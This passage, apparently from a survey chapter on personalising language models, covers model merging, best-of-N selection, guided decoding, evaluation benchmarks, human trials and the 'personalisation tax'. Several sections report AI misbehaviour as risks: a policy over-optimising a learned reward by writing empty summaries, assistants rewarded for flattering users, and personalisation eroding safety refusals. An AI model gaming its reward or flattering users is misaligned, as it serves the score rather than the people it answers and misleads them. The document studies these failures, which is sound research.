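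In a human study of FSPO, fifty people first made some comparisons and then judged answers to new questions, 11 in all. They preferred FSPO's answer to the original model's 68.2 per cent of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset 72.3 per cent of the time. This is one of the few tests in which people judged answers personalised for them, and the synthetic training evidently carried over to real users. But neither of the other models had gone through ordinary, non-personalised preference training on the same comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation.

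FSPO also needs one training run, though on a large dataset. Each answer takes longer because the prompt includes the comparisons, and longer still if the policy writes a description first.

### Merging models trained on different rewards

Another approach is to train one policy for brevity and another for depth, then average their weights in proportions that suit the user. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, write the merged model as

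$$\theta_u = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

where θᵢ is the full set of weights of the policy trained on reward *i*. The nurse's model might be 80 per cent the brevity policy and 20 per cent the depth policy.

It is surprising that merging the policies' weights works, since a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The policies must start from the same pretrained model so that their weights stay close during fine-tuning. Rame and colleagues then expect the merged model to score at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. If the brevity policy scores 1 for brevity and 0 for depth, and the depth policy scores the reverse, an equal mixture should score at least 0.5 on both.

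One test of this used LLaMA-7B and two reward models, one favouring complete news summaries and the other factual ones. Training one model on each reward and merging the two in different proportions gave nearly the same trade-offs as training a separate model for each balance of the rewards. Reward models scored all of these summaries, so the result shows that merging can balance two scores, but not whether readers would notice the difference.

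Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied merging to user preferences in *Personalized Soups*. They trained six policies, one for each of the opposing styles in the P-SOUPS data, and merged three at a time to serve eight simulated users. The main alternative was a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written in the prompt. Merging becomes more attractive as the number of choices grows, because with ten two-way choices the developer would train 20 policies instead of training one policy on 1,024 combinations.

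GPT-4, used as a simulated judge, chose the merged policies over the prompted policy 53 per cent of the time. It also rated ordinary RLHF the most helpful in general, which suggests that adapting to a user made all the personalised methods less helpful in general.

Twenty-four crowdworkers disagreed with GPT-4, preferring the prompted policy to merging 56 per cent of the time. They still preferred merging to describing the preferences to the original model, by 62.5 to 37.5 per cent. The crowdworkers judged how well each answer matched its assigned preference, such as "concise", so the study measured control over style and not whether they liked the answers. Jang and colleagues also used reward on the 50 test prompts to choose which version of each trained policy to keep, which may have inflated the trained methods' results.

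A merged model needs no more computing resources to run than an ordinary one, although a server with many users has to handle many different mixtures. For a new user, the developer needs only the proportions. The user can set these directly, or the system can choose them by testing several mixtures against the user's reward. Merging can't produce a style that none of the merged policies has. The developer would have to train another policy for that, but could keep the existing ones.

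### Choosing among several answers

The developer can also leave the policy unchanged. In best-of-*N* selection, the policy writes *N* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_N\}} r_u(x, y)$$

Only the order of the scores matters, so even a mild preference can outweigh the shared model's tendencies if a suitable answer is among the candidates. If the long answer has probability 0.02, the probability that at least one of *N* candidates is long is 1 − 0.98ᴺ, which is 15 per cent for eight candidates and 73 per cent for 64. With 64 candidates, the student would get the long answer far more often than under the reweighted policy with β = 1, but the system would have to write 64 answers for each question.

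Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much such selection could gain. Their nine datasets covered headlines, titles and tweets from LaMP, long answers from LaMP-QA, and explanations of why a product or place suits a user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the candidates with the user's profile in its prompt. The researchers picked the candidate with the greatest word overlap with the user's reference text, measured by ROUGE-L. A real system doesn't have the reference text, so this result is an upper limit. It kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 64.

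General reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, could make little use of a larger choice of candidates. With 64 candidates, the best model achieved at most 23 per cent of the possible gain, and on the long answers it did no better than picking a candidate at random. More candidates help only if the scoring method can distinguish between answers that are all fluent and relevant.

Ma and colleagues' alternative, a factorised ranking model, separates processing the text from scoring it. While the policy handles the question, the profile and an answer, it computes a hidden state for each. A small network with 2.8 million weights takes these three vectors and outputs a score:

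$$\hat{r}_u(x,y) = f(h_x, h_u, h_y)$$

To train the ranking model, the researchers had the policy write 64 answers per prompt and labelled each with its ROUGE-L overlap with the user's reference text. Training therefore requires reference texts, but applying the model to a new user requires only a profile.

The ranking model beat four general reward models on all nine datasets, scoring 0.010 to 0.048 higher on ROUGE-L than the best of them. It also did best on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that it had not been trained on. An 8-billion-weight reward model fine-tuned on each dataset scored 0.004 to 0.026 higher on ROUGE-L than the largest version of the ranking model.

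Scoring 64 candidates took 0.1 milliseconds, compared with an average of 2.4 seconds for the large reward models. This speed depends on the system saving the hidden states while it writes the candidates. The researchers' own software recomputed them, which added 0.13 seconds. Writing the candidates takes longer than scoring them this way, at 0.65 seconds for 64 short texts and about 11 seconds for 64 long answers.

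The ranking model may adapt little to individual users. When Ma and colleagues gave it another user's information on the three explanation datasets, its ROUGE-L score changed by at most 0.0008. The same was true of the other trained methods they compared, including PReF and VPL. They argue that the profile in the prompt has already personalised the candidates, so the ranking model only has to choose the best match. Given these results, it may mostly have learned what reference texts tend to look like, whoever the user is. Ma and colleagues did not have people judge its selections.

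### Steering each token

Reward-guided decoding avoids writing many complete answers by using the reward at every token. Given the text so far, *y* with the subscript "<*t*", it scores each candidate token *w* as

$$\text{score}(w) = \log \pi(w \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, w)$$

and picks the highest. Suppose the policy has written one sentence about insulin for the student. It can stop there or continue with "The", which would probably begin an explanation of the receptor.

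| Next token | Policy's probability | Student's reward | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| "The" | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.90 | 0.50 |

The answer ends with λ = 1 and continues with λ = 2. If the system samples a token instead of taking the highest-scoring one, λ corresponds to 1/β in the reweighting formula, and "The" has a 55 per cent chance of being chosen with λ = 2.

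A word like "The" has no value to the student in itself, so the reward model has to estimate how good the answer will be if it continues from there, but most reward models learn only from complete answers. The system also has to compute many scores. If it considers ten tokens at each step, a 200-token answer needs 2,000 scores. But the policy needs no training, and a new user can start as soon as the reward model can score answers for them.

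Ma and colleagues use their ranking model for a version that needs less computation. When the policy is uncertain about the next token, the system calculates which change to the hidden state would most increase the ranking score, and raises the probabilities of tokens in that direction. It intervened on 4 to 39 per cent of steps, depending on the dataset. On seven of the nine datasets, its result fell between those of a single random candidate and the best of four.

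Even this modest gain may not come from the steering. The guided system always took the highest-scoring token, while the candidates for best-of-*N* were sampled randomly, which tends to produce more erratic text. Raising the uncertainty threshold so that the system intervened much less barely changed the scores.

The table compares the costs and evidence. "Automatic results" covers tests in which software judged the answers.

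| Method | Training | Extra cost per answer | New user | Human studies | Automatic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | One run on all users' comparisons | A few vectors in the prompt | Generic vectors and any profile | None | 62–66% wins over ordinary DPO on PRISM |
| FSPO | One run on many synthetic users | Comparisons in the prompt, and sometimes a written description | 4 to 8 comparisons | 68% wins over the original model | 83–90% wins over the original model |
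| Merged policies | One run per preference | None after merging | Mixing proportions | Lost to a prompted policy, 44% to 56% | Beat the prompted policy, 53% to 47% |
| Best-of-*N* with the ranking model | A small network | *N* answers, with very cheap scoring | A profile | None | Best of five selectors on nine datasets |
| Guided decoding with the ranking model | The same small network | Small | A profile | None | Between one candidate and the best of four on seven of nine datasets |

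### Learning from ordinary conversations

Most people won't keep comparing answers for long, but they do react to the answers they get. If the nurse replies "shorter, please", he has rejected the answer and said why. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose applying reinforcement learning to conversations like these.

A developer can turn such a reply into training data by having a model rewrite the first answer to meet the request. The rewritten answer becomes the preferred one and the original the rejected one, and the pair can go into P-RLHF's loss under the nurse's user ID. These pairs have an advantage over ratings by hired annotators because they come from his own question and complaint.

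The pairs can also mislead. He may want a shorter answer only this time, because a patient is waiting. The rewrite may drop a necessary warning along with the extra detail, and training would then treat the omission as his preference. If he doesn't reply, he may have been satisfied or given up. Learning from replies such as "thanks, that's reassuring" can reward flattery. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made this risk familiar.

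Other systems ask users to compare answers during use. Ma and colleagues describe two, T-POP (2025) and UserAlign (2026), which treat the choice of what to ask as a bandit problem, where each step has to balance learning more against doing well now. For the nurse, this could mean occasionally showing him two answers to a question he has just asked, and doing so less often as his preferences become clear. Neither system has to retrain the policy, so a mistaken inference is easier to undo than one already trained into the weights.

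### Over-optimising a few judgements

All these methods favour answers with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. The danger is greater when the reward is learned from only a few judgements. Suppose the nurse compared five pairs of answers and chose the shorter one each time. A reward that increases as answers get shorter fits his choices perfectly, but it also gives its highest score to an empty answer, which he has never seen and would not want.

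In Li and colleagues' test with simulated annotators, three always preferred the shorter summary, and the policy trained for them ended its response at once and wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as the correct optimum, which it is under the rule they gave those annotators, but a real person who always picked the shorter of two summaries would still expect a summary. The same method ranked 94 per cent of these annotators' held-out pairs correctly, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen no problem. The training data contained no empty summaries, and a test made of similar pairs can't show how the policy behaves outside them.

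Random scoring errors also cause problems, especially in best-of-*N* selection. Suppose 64 answers are equally good, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score will be about 2.3 too high on average, compared with 1.0 when there are four answers. The larger pool raises the chosen answer's score without improving the answer. If some answers score highly because of a real flaw, such as a missing warning, a larger pool makes the result worse. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one general reward model chose worse scholarly titles as the pool grew, with ROUGE-L falling by 0.038 between one candidate and 64.

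The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that the reward keeps rising while the user's judgements of new answers level off or fall. A developer can check for this by increasing *N* or reducing β in steps and asking users to judge answers at each step. It also helps to read the answers, which may get shorter with every update, or all mention the nurse's ward, because optimisation has favoured one trait that reliably scores well.

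A larger β or a smaller *N* limits the damage. So does IPO's fixed target, since even a user who always prefers the shorter answer then gives the policy no reason to widen the gap for ever. The developer can also mix the personal reward with the shared one and let the personal share grow with the number of comparisons *n*:

$$r = (1-k)\,r_{\text{shared}} + k\,r_u, \qquad k = \frac{n}{n+20}$$

The constant 20 is an example, and the developer should choose the value by testing on held-out users. With a constant of 20, the nurse's personal reward would have a weight of 0.2 after five comparisons and 0.5 after 20. An empty answer would then score badly on the shared part of the reward, which was trained on feedback from people who expected an answer.

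## Testing whether the output fits the user

A developer can check the nurse's reward model by counting how many of his held-out choices it predicts. The policy that learned to write empty summaries would have passed that check, so the developer also has to read what the system writes. Even a suitable answer may do the nurse little good, so the developer needs a third test of whether the system serves him better.

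Different tests of fit can give different results. A system might correctly rank a detailed explanation of insulin above a one-sentence answer for the student, yet write her a detailed explanation that leaves out the receptor. She might also enjoy an explanation, give it the highest rating and still fail her exam.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | The system's choice between two existing answers and the user's choice | Whether the system can write such an answer |
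| Overlap with the user's text | Words in the output and words the user wrote | Good answers in other words |
| Authorship verification | The style of the output and the user's style | Whether the answer is correct or useful |
| Model judge | The output and a description of the user | Anything the description leaves out |
| User-specific rubric | The output and a list of points the user wants covered | Wishes that aren't on the list, such as length |
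| Human trial | Users' reactions to different outputs | Effects that users don't notice or that come later |

### Reward accuracy and what the system writes

Much of the research on user-specific reward models reports only how well they rank answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether good rankings lead to good text. They trained reward models by several methods, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL, and adapted them to new users. They then used most of these models to guide an unchanged language model's output token by token.

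| Dataset | Training users | New users | Reward model | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 10, with 2,097 comparisons each | 31, with 100 each | SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 135 million to 1.7 billion weights |
| PRISM | 1,232, with about 22 each | 139, with about 15 each | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.5 to 7 billion weights |
| Pref-LaMP | 485, with about 49 each | 126, with about 49 each | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.5 to 7 billion weights |

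Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the user's chosen answer the higher score. Policy accuracy is the same share, but calculated with the score that guides decoding, added up over the tokens of each answer:

$$s(y) = \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, y_t)\big]$$

These are some of the results on Reddit TL;DR, with the largest policy:

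| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM, a pooled model built to score tokens | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Policy without guidance | – | 64.6% |

The ordinary pooled model scored 20 points higher than GenARM on reward accuracy but slightly lower on policy accuracy. Every method except LoRe had lower policy accuracy than the unguided policy.

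Rezk and colleagues compare the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy, which means the measures agree on which of two methods is better between 54 and about 66 per cent of the time. Only eight methods had both scores, so these figures are imprecise. LoRe came first on both measures and accounts for much of the agreement. Without it, the average scores for the smallest policy put 10 of the remaining 21 pairs of methods in the same order, which is no better than chance.

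On PRISM the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.29, and no personalised reward model beat the pooled one. The pooled model's reward accuracy was 77.9 per cent and the best personalised model's was 74.3, but this test used only one comparison from each new user. On all the test data, the scores were 64.5 and 62.7 per cent.

Some of the mismatch may come from how policy accuracy is defined. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves reward accuracy unchanged but can change policy accuracy, because the constant is added once per token and so raises a longer answer's total more. Suppose the student prefers a 100-token answer to a 20-token one. The policy's log-probability averages −1 per token in both, and the reward averages 0.6 per token in the long answer and 0.5 in the short one. With λ = 1, the total is −40 for the long answer and −10 for the short one, so the pair counts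 as an error. Adding 1 to every reward changes the totals to 60 and 10, and the pair counts as correct. But the system would write the same text either way, because the constant raises every candidate token's score equally.

### The Pref-LaMP test

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test the text a model writes. It uses a LaMP task in which the model reads a scholarly abstract and tries to produce the title its author chose. The preferred answer in each pair is the real title, and the rejected one is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The policy also writes its own title, which is compared with the real one using ROUGE, reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

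| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5 billion weights | ROUGE-1, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, with weights and features trained in turn | 85.0% | 35.1 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

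LoRe and the pooled model differ by 19 points in reward accuracy, but the titles generated with them scored the same. With the largest policy, putting eight of the user's past comparisons in the prompt worked better than guidance by any reward model, and the margin was about 3 points when the comparisons were chosen by retrieval. With policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, guidance by a reward model did better than retrieved examples.

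The study also shows that a reward model's scores can mislead a developer when the same model has guided the text. GenARM's titles beat those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter policy 99.8 per cent of the time on the reward model's scores, but overlapped slightly less with the real titles. The pooled model won 99.9 per cent of the time but gained only half a ROUGE point.

These results support testing the output directly, but Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personalisation. The rejected title describes a different paper, so a reward model can reject it using the abstract, without any information about the author. This may be why the pooled model did so well. The near-identical ROUGE scores also suggest that most of the reward models hardly changed which tokens the policy chose. If so, the quality of their rankings could not have affected the output much.

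Retrieval has a particular advantage in this task because the titles of an author's similar papers often contain words that belong in the new title. Even random examples from the user added 2 points with the largest policy. Rezk and colleagues did not try examples from another user, so some of that gain may come from showing the model what academic titles look like.

Rezk and colleagues also found that results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable. They used the choices of PRISM's real participants, whereas PReF's published results used choices GPT-4o-mini made while role-playing the participants, with exactly 50 simulated users for each pair of answers.

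### Rubrics and Personalized RewardBench

The student can't supply a reference text for her question about insulin, but she can explain what she wants to know. Salemi and Zamani's LaMP-QA uses such explanations. Each item has a question, the asker's earlier questions and the explanations that came with them, and a rubric of about five points the answer should cover. For the student, the points might be the receptor, the transporter proteins and glycogen storage. An answer gets credit for covering them in any wording.

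*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns LaMP-QA's test questions into a benchmark for reward models. It has 2,830 pairs of answers, each pair for a different user. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, with instructions to follow the user's rubric in the preferred one and to avoid the rubric's points in the rejected one.

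Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that the annotators criticised. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the rubric, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. Ma, Gao and colleagues describe both sets as equal in general quality, but the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. An answer that leaves out what somebody wanted to know probably looks less helpful to anyone.

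Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 75.94 per cent on the lifestyle questions, against 50 per cent for chance. By default, the reward models do not receive the user's profile, because general reward models have not learned to use it. The score therefore measures how far general good sense agrees with personal criteria, not how well a model infers what a user wants. When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave Gemini the rubric, it chose correctly 98 to 99 per cent of the time.

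Adding the user's profile to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict the rubric from the profile, then giving the reward model the predicted points, restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. With personalised reward models, the profile improved 12 of 15 results when the underlying language model was Llama-3.1-8B, but only 5 of 15 when it was the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

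Ma, Gao and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts the quality of new answers. They used six general reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a policy with 0.5 billion weights, and separately to train that policy with PPO. Another model scored how well the results met the rubrics.

| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion weights | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
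| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Policy alone | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model also produced the best answers with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate one came second with both. Of three measures that give most weight to the top of the ranking, only normalised discounted cumulative gain was above 0.9 out of 1. Rank-biased overlap was 0.57 for both methods, and a weighted Kendall correlation was 0.34 for best-of-16 and 0.48 for PPO. Spearman's correlation, which counts the whole ranking, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Older benchmarks built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena scored only 0.03 to 0.14.

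With six models, a random order would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma, Gao and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, which makes the accuracies fairly precise, but they still had only six models to rank. They also ran PPO without the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point, and two of the six trained policies met the rubrics less well than the original.

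### Whether the two studies conflict

Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy poorly predicts what a system writes, while Ma, Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark predicts it well. However, both studies found a similarly weak relationship in a small sample of methods. Converting the averages in the table to Kendall's correlation gives 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO, and Rezk and colleagues found 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit TL;DR.

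Any remaining difference may come partly from how the systems used the rewards. Best-of-*N* selection and PPO both score complete answers, as ordinary reward models are trained to do, while guided decoding needs a score after every token. The studies also measured success differently. On Pref-LaMP, a title had to share words with the author's own, while an answer in the other study had to cover the points in a rubric.

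A more important difference is that the six reward models in the table had no information about the user, so their results don't show whether better personal rankings lead to better personal answers. Rezk and colleagues tested that, but mostly with guided decoding and small reward models. A developer who plans to use best-of-*N* with a personalised reward model can't rely on either study and has to test that combination.

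### Authorship verification

When the nurse asks for a message to his manager, the output should sound like him. ROUGE is a poor test of this because it mostly reflects shared subject matter. Authorship verification uses a model trained on many people's writing to judge whether the same person wrote two texts.

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, applied such a model, LUAR, to 50 bloggers. Qwen 3, with 32 billion weights, wrote five posts for each blogger by each of four methods, or 1,000 in all. One method gave it no information about the author. The others used five sample posts, a written style profile, or the author's posts alongside contrasting ones from other people. The prompts were neutral summaries of real posts, because Sawant found that a post's first sentence revealed too much about its author. With first sentences as prompts, a model judge attributed half of the unpersonalised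 posts to the blogger, compared with 22 per cent when the prompts were summaries.

| Texts compared, in groups of five | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Generated posts and the target blogger's, best method | 0.508 |
| Generated posts and the target blogger's, no author information | 0.484 |

By this measure, the generated posts resembled their targets less than two unrelated bloggers resembled each other. Personalisation raised the similarity by at most 0.024.

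The generated posts differed according to the blogger they imitated, but within a range that LUAR places far from human writing. When Sawant compared generated posts with each other, two posts for the same blogger were more alike than two for different bloggers 91.8 per cent of the time. Subject matter may explain part of this result, since each blogger's prompts came from that blogger's own posts. When he compared generated posts with real ones, they were closer to the right blogger's posts than to a wrong blogger's only 63.2 per cent of the time.

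LUAR was trained on human posts from Reddit and no machine-written text, so the low scores may partly be due to the unfamiliar kind of text. The blogs are also about 20 years old, and Sawant did not ask readers whether the posts sounded like their authors. A developer can use authorship verification to compare methods for the nurse's message, but a high score would not be a reason to trust an answer about insulin.

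### Whether a model can judge for a user

Trials with real users are slow, so researchers often ask a language model to judge the output instead. A model can do this fairly well when it has the user's criteria and the answers clearly differ. In Ma, Gao and colleagues' study, a model given the rubric agreed with the annotators on the better answer in 97.5 per cent of pairs. This was an easy test, because the annotators used the same rubric and the researchers had built each pair so that only one answer met it.

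Judges do much worse when they have to work out the criteria themselves. In the simulation by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's rankings had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.22 with those of the people it stood in for, even after it had read their conversations.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this in *PERSONAJUDGE* by giving judges more information about how a person decides. They collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or neither. The annotators then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. A judge with one to eight of a person's past judgements in its prompt was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than one with no information about the person. The explanations helped most, while records of what people had looked at and for how long often made the judge worse.

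The 9.9-point figure is for the best of many combinations of model and data, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. He and colleagues also found that people who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to simulate. This is a serious weakness for testing personalisation, because these people have the most to gain from it.

Tests can also be circular. In *PERSONALBENCH*, one model listed each blogger's stylistic traits, and a judge checked for them in the generated posts. Posts based on a written style profile showed 54 per cent of the traits, while the bloggers' real posts showed only 43 per cent. Writing a style profile is much the same task as listing traits, so the judge mostly rewarded posts for following a similar list. The model also listed very different traits each time it repeated the task.

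Judges also disagree with each other. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three models check the same responses for inappropriate agreement with the user, and they flagged between 30.6 and 42.1 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.52. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even a single judge's criteria change with the pair of answers, including when the question is the same. Writing one rubric for each question and using it for every pair reduced this inconsistency substantially.

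The question given to the judge also matters. *PGMem* (2026) bases part of its score on whether an answer reads as tailored to a specific individual, but the judge can't see who that individual is. An answer that mentions a surgical ward would pass even if the system gave it to the student. *LUNAR* (2026) has a better design. Its judge compares a personalised answer with a generic one, without knowing which is which, and scores how well each covers the user's needs.

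### Trials with people

Personalisation has done less well when humans judge the answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gave five language models facts about a user that human annotators had marked as relevant to the question. Three annotators compared the personalised answers with generic ones. Even with recent models, the benefit was marginal, and with some open-source models the personalised answers were worse. The annotators were judging on the user's behalf, and the users themselves might have seen more value in the personalised answers.

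Kirk, Liu and colleagues asked the users themselves about four models, without telling them which was which. The first was the original Llama-3.1-8B. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third was trained with P-RLHF, using vectors for each participant learned from that person's choices two years earlier. The fourth was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion weights and a description of the participant in its prompt.

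| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| DPO on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the pooled choices. The personal vectors added 1.5 points out of 100 to the ratings, and when participants ranked the models after longer conversations, the difference between the two trained models was too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing P-RLHF only with the original model would have made all 5.8 points look like an effect of personalisation.

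Length also affected the results. Both trained models wrote longer replies than the original, and the prompted model wrote shorter ones. When length was adjusted for, the P-RLHF model kept a significant advantage over the original, but most of the prompted model's disadvantage disappeared. So the result is not strong evidence against written profiles, particularly since stronger models may use them better.

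People may prefer a reply without benefiting from it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that participants also gave higher ratings to more flattering replies, but did not test whether anyone had learned more or made a better decision. Testing that takes longer studies with a comparison group. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days. One group used a model with access to their earlier conversations, a second used a model with their answers to a survey, and a third used a model with no personal information. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, but without the third group they could easily have been attributed to personalisation.

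### A test protocol

A developer can test whether an assistant fits its users by combining the best features of these studies. The test users should be people whose data wasn't used to train the shared parts of the system. The system builds a profile from each user's history and should then be tested on questions that the same user asked later. The developer also has to check that the profile doesn't give away the answers, the way the bloggers' first sentences gave away their style.

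Each user then compares answers from three versions of the system, which differ only in the profile they receive.

| Comparison | What a win for the first version shows |
|---|---|
| User's own profile against no profile | The personalised system is better overall |
| Another user's profile against no profile | Having any profile improves the answers |
| User's own profile against another user's | The system has fitted the answers to this user |

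Suppose answers with the user's own profile beat answers with no profile 60 per cent of the time, and answers with another user's profile beat them 56 per cent of the time. Most of the gain would then not come from adapting to the individual. The borrowed profile should have the same format and length as the user's own, and its owner has to agree to its use. Swapping only preferences is best, since an answer that mentions a stranger's job would reveal which profile was used.

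The developer should make the version without a profile as good as possible, which usually means including pooled preference training. If the system uses a reward model, the developer should also test retrieved examples in the prompt, since these did better in Rezk and colleagues' tests with larger policies. The developer should show the answers in random order, with no sign of which version produced them, and adjust for length in the analysis.

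About a fifth of the pairs should appear twice, some time apart and with the answers in the opposite order. If users make the same choice a fraction *c* of the time, and slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, then a recorded win rate *w* corresponds to a settled preference of

$$0.5 + \frac{w - 0.5}{\sqrt{2c - 1}}$$

With *w* at 0.60 and *c* at 0.8, users actually prefer the personalised answer on about 63 per cent of pairs. If *c* is close to 0.5, the win rate can't be used to tell which answer they prefer.

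An average can hide people whom personalisation harms, so the developer should report results for each user, including how many did worse than with no profile. However, an individual user's result may be due to chance. If the nurse has no real preference and makes 12 comparisons, she still has a 7 per cent chance of choosing the personalised answer at least nine times. Among 1,000 such users, about 73 would appear to benefit greatly. Retesting the users who seemed to gain or lose, with new questions, shows which results last.

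The margin of error should also depend on the number of users, not just the number of comparisons. If 200 users make ten comparisons each, treating all 2,000 comparisons as independent gives a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. If users' true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct margin is about 3.4 points. Recruiting more users therefore reduces the margin more than asking each user for more comparisons.

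Model judges can reduce the work by removing clearly bad versions before the trial, if the developer has checked the judges against these users' own choices. Separate tests should cover safety and truthfulness, which users often can't judge. The developer should also measure an outcome the personalised answers are meant to improve. For example, the student could take a short quiz on insulin a week later, and the nurse could report whether he had to ask again before he could answer his patient.

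## Factual errors, unsafe answers and excessive agreement

Users' preferences are a poor guide to some of the harms of personalisation. The student can tell whether an explanation of insulin is as detailed as she wants, but not whether it is true. If her profile made the assistant less accurate, less safe or more likely to agree with her, she might like its answers just as much. Developers have to test for these problems directly, usually by asking the system the same questions with and without the user's information.

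### The personalisation tax

Dong and colleagues use the term "personalisation tax" for the loss of general ability or safety that personalisation causes. They measured it while comparing eight ways to predict users' choices on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and data from the five busiest annotators in Reddit TL;DR. The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate reward model for each user, VPL, group preference optimisation and a reward model trained with P-RLHF's loss. All the reward models started from Llama-2-7B.

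The model trained with P-RLHF's loss learns from all users at once. It was the most accurate on every dataset, beating the second-best method, separate models, by up to 6 per cent. Putting three of the user's past comparisons in a prompt worked little better than guessing. The methods differed most, by up to 36 per cent, where users disagreed strongly. On Reddit TL;DR, every method except the prompt did about equally well.

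The model with the best average result was not the best for every user. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. For this user, the pooled model performed poorly, the separate model performed well, and the model with shared learning fell in between.

To measure the tax, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' comparisons. They then tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better, for example because it refuses a dangerous request. For the simulated users of PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the models predicted choices much better than before, but their safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20 per cent. For the Reddit annotators, prediction accuracy and RewardBench scores both stayed about the same.

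The users' comparisons probably explain the loss. A P-SOUPS user who likes detailed, friendly answers picks them whatever the question, so the data does little to keep the model's scores for curt refusals high. The more a user's choices differ from what the model already predicts, the more its weights have to change, and nothing in the training preserves how it scores answers in other respects.

Dong and colleagues ran this test only with separate reward models, on a base model from 2023, and the two datasets that showed a drop both used simulated users. If a reward model wrongly scores a dangerous answer above a safe one, the user sees the dangerous answer only if the policy writes it and no other check stops it. The 20 per cent figure is therefore evidence of a risk in one way of training, not an estimate of how much less safe a personalised assistant would be. Fine-tuning the policy itself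 can weaken its refusals more directly, as the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

### Different quality for different people

Even one sentence about the user can change how well a model works. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told models that the user was, for example, a Christian, a lesbian or a senior citizen, testing 31 identities from seven categories. They measured utility by accuracy on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming, and safety by how often the model declined unsafe requests.

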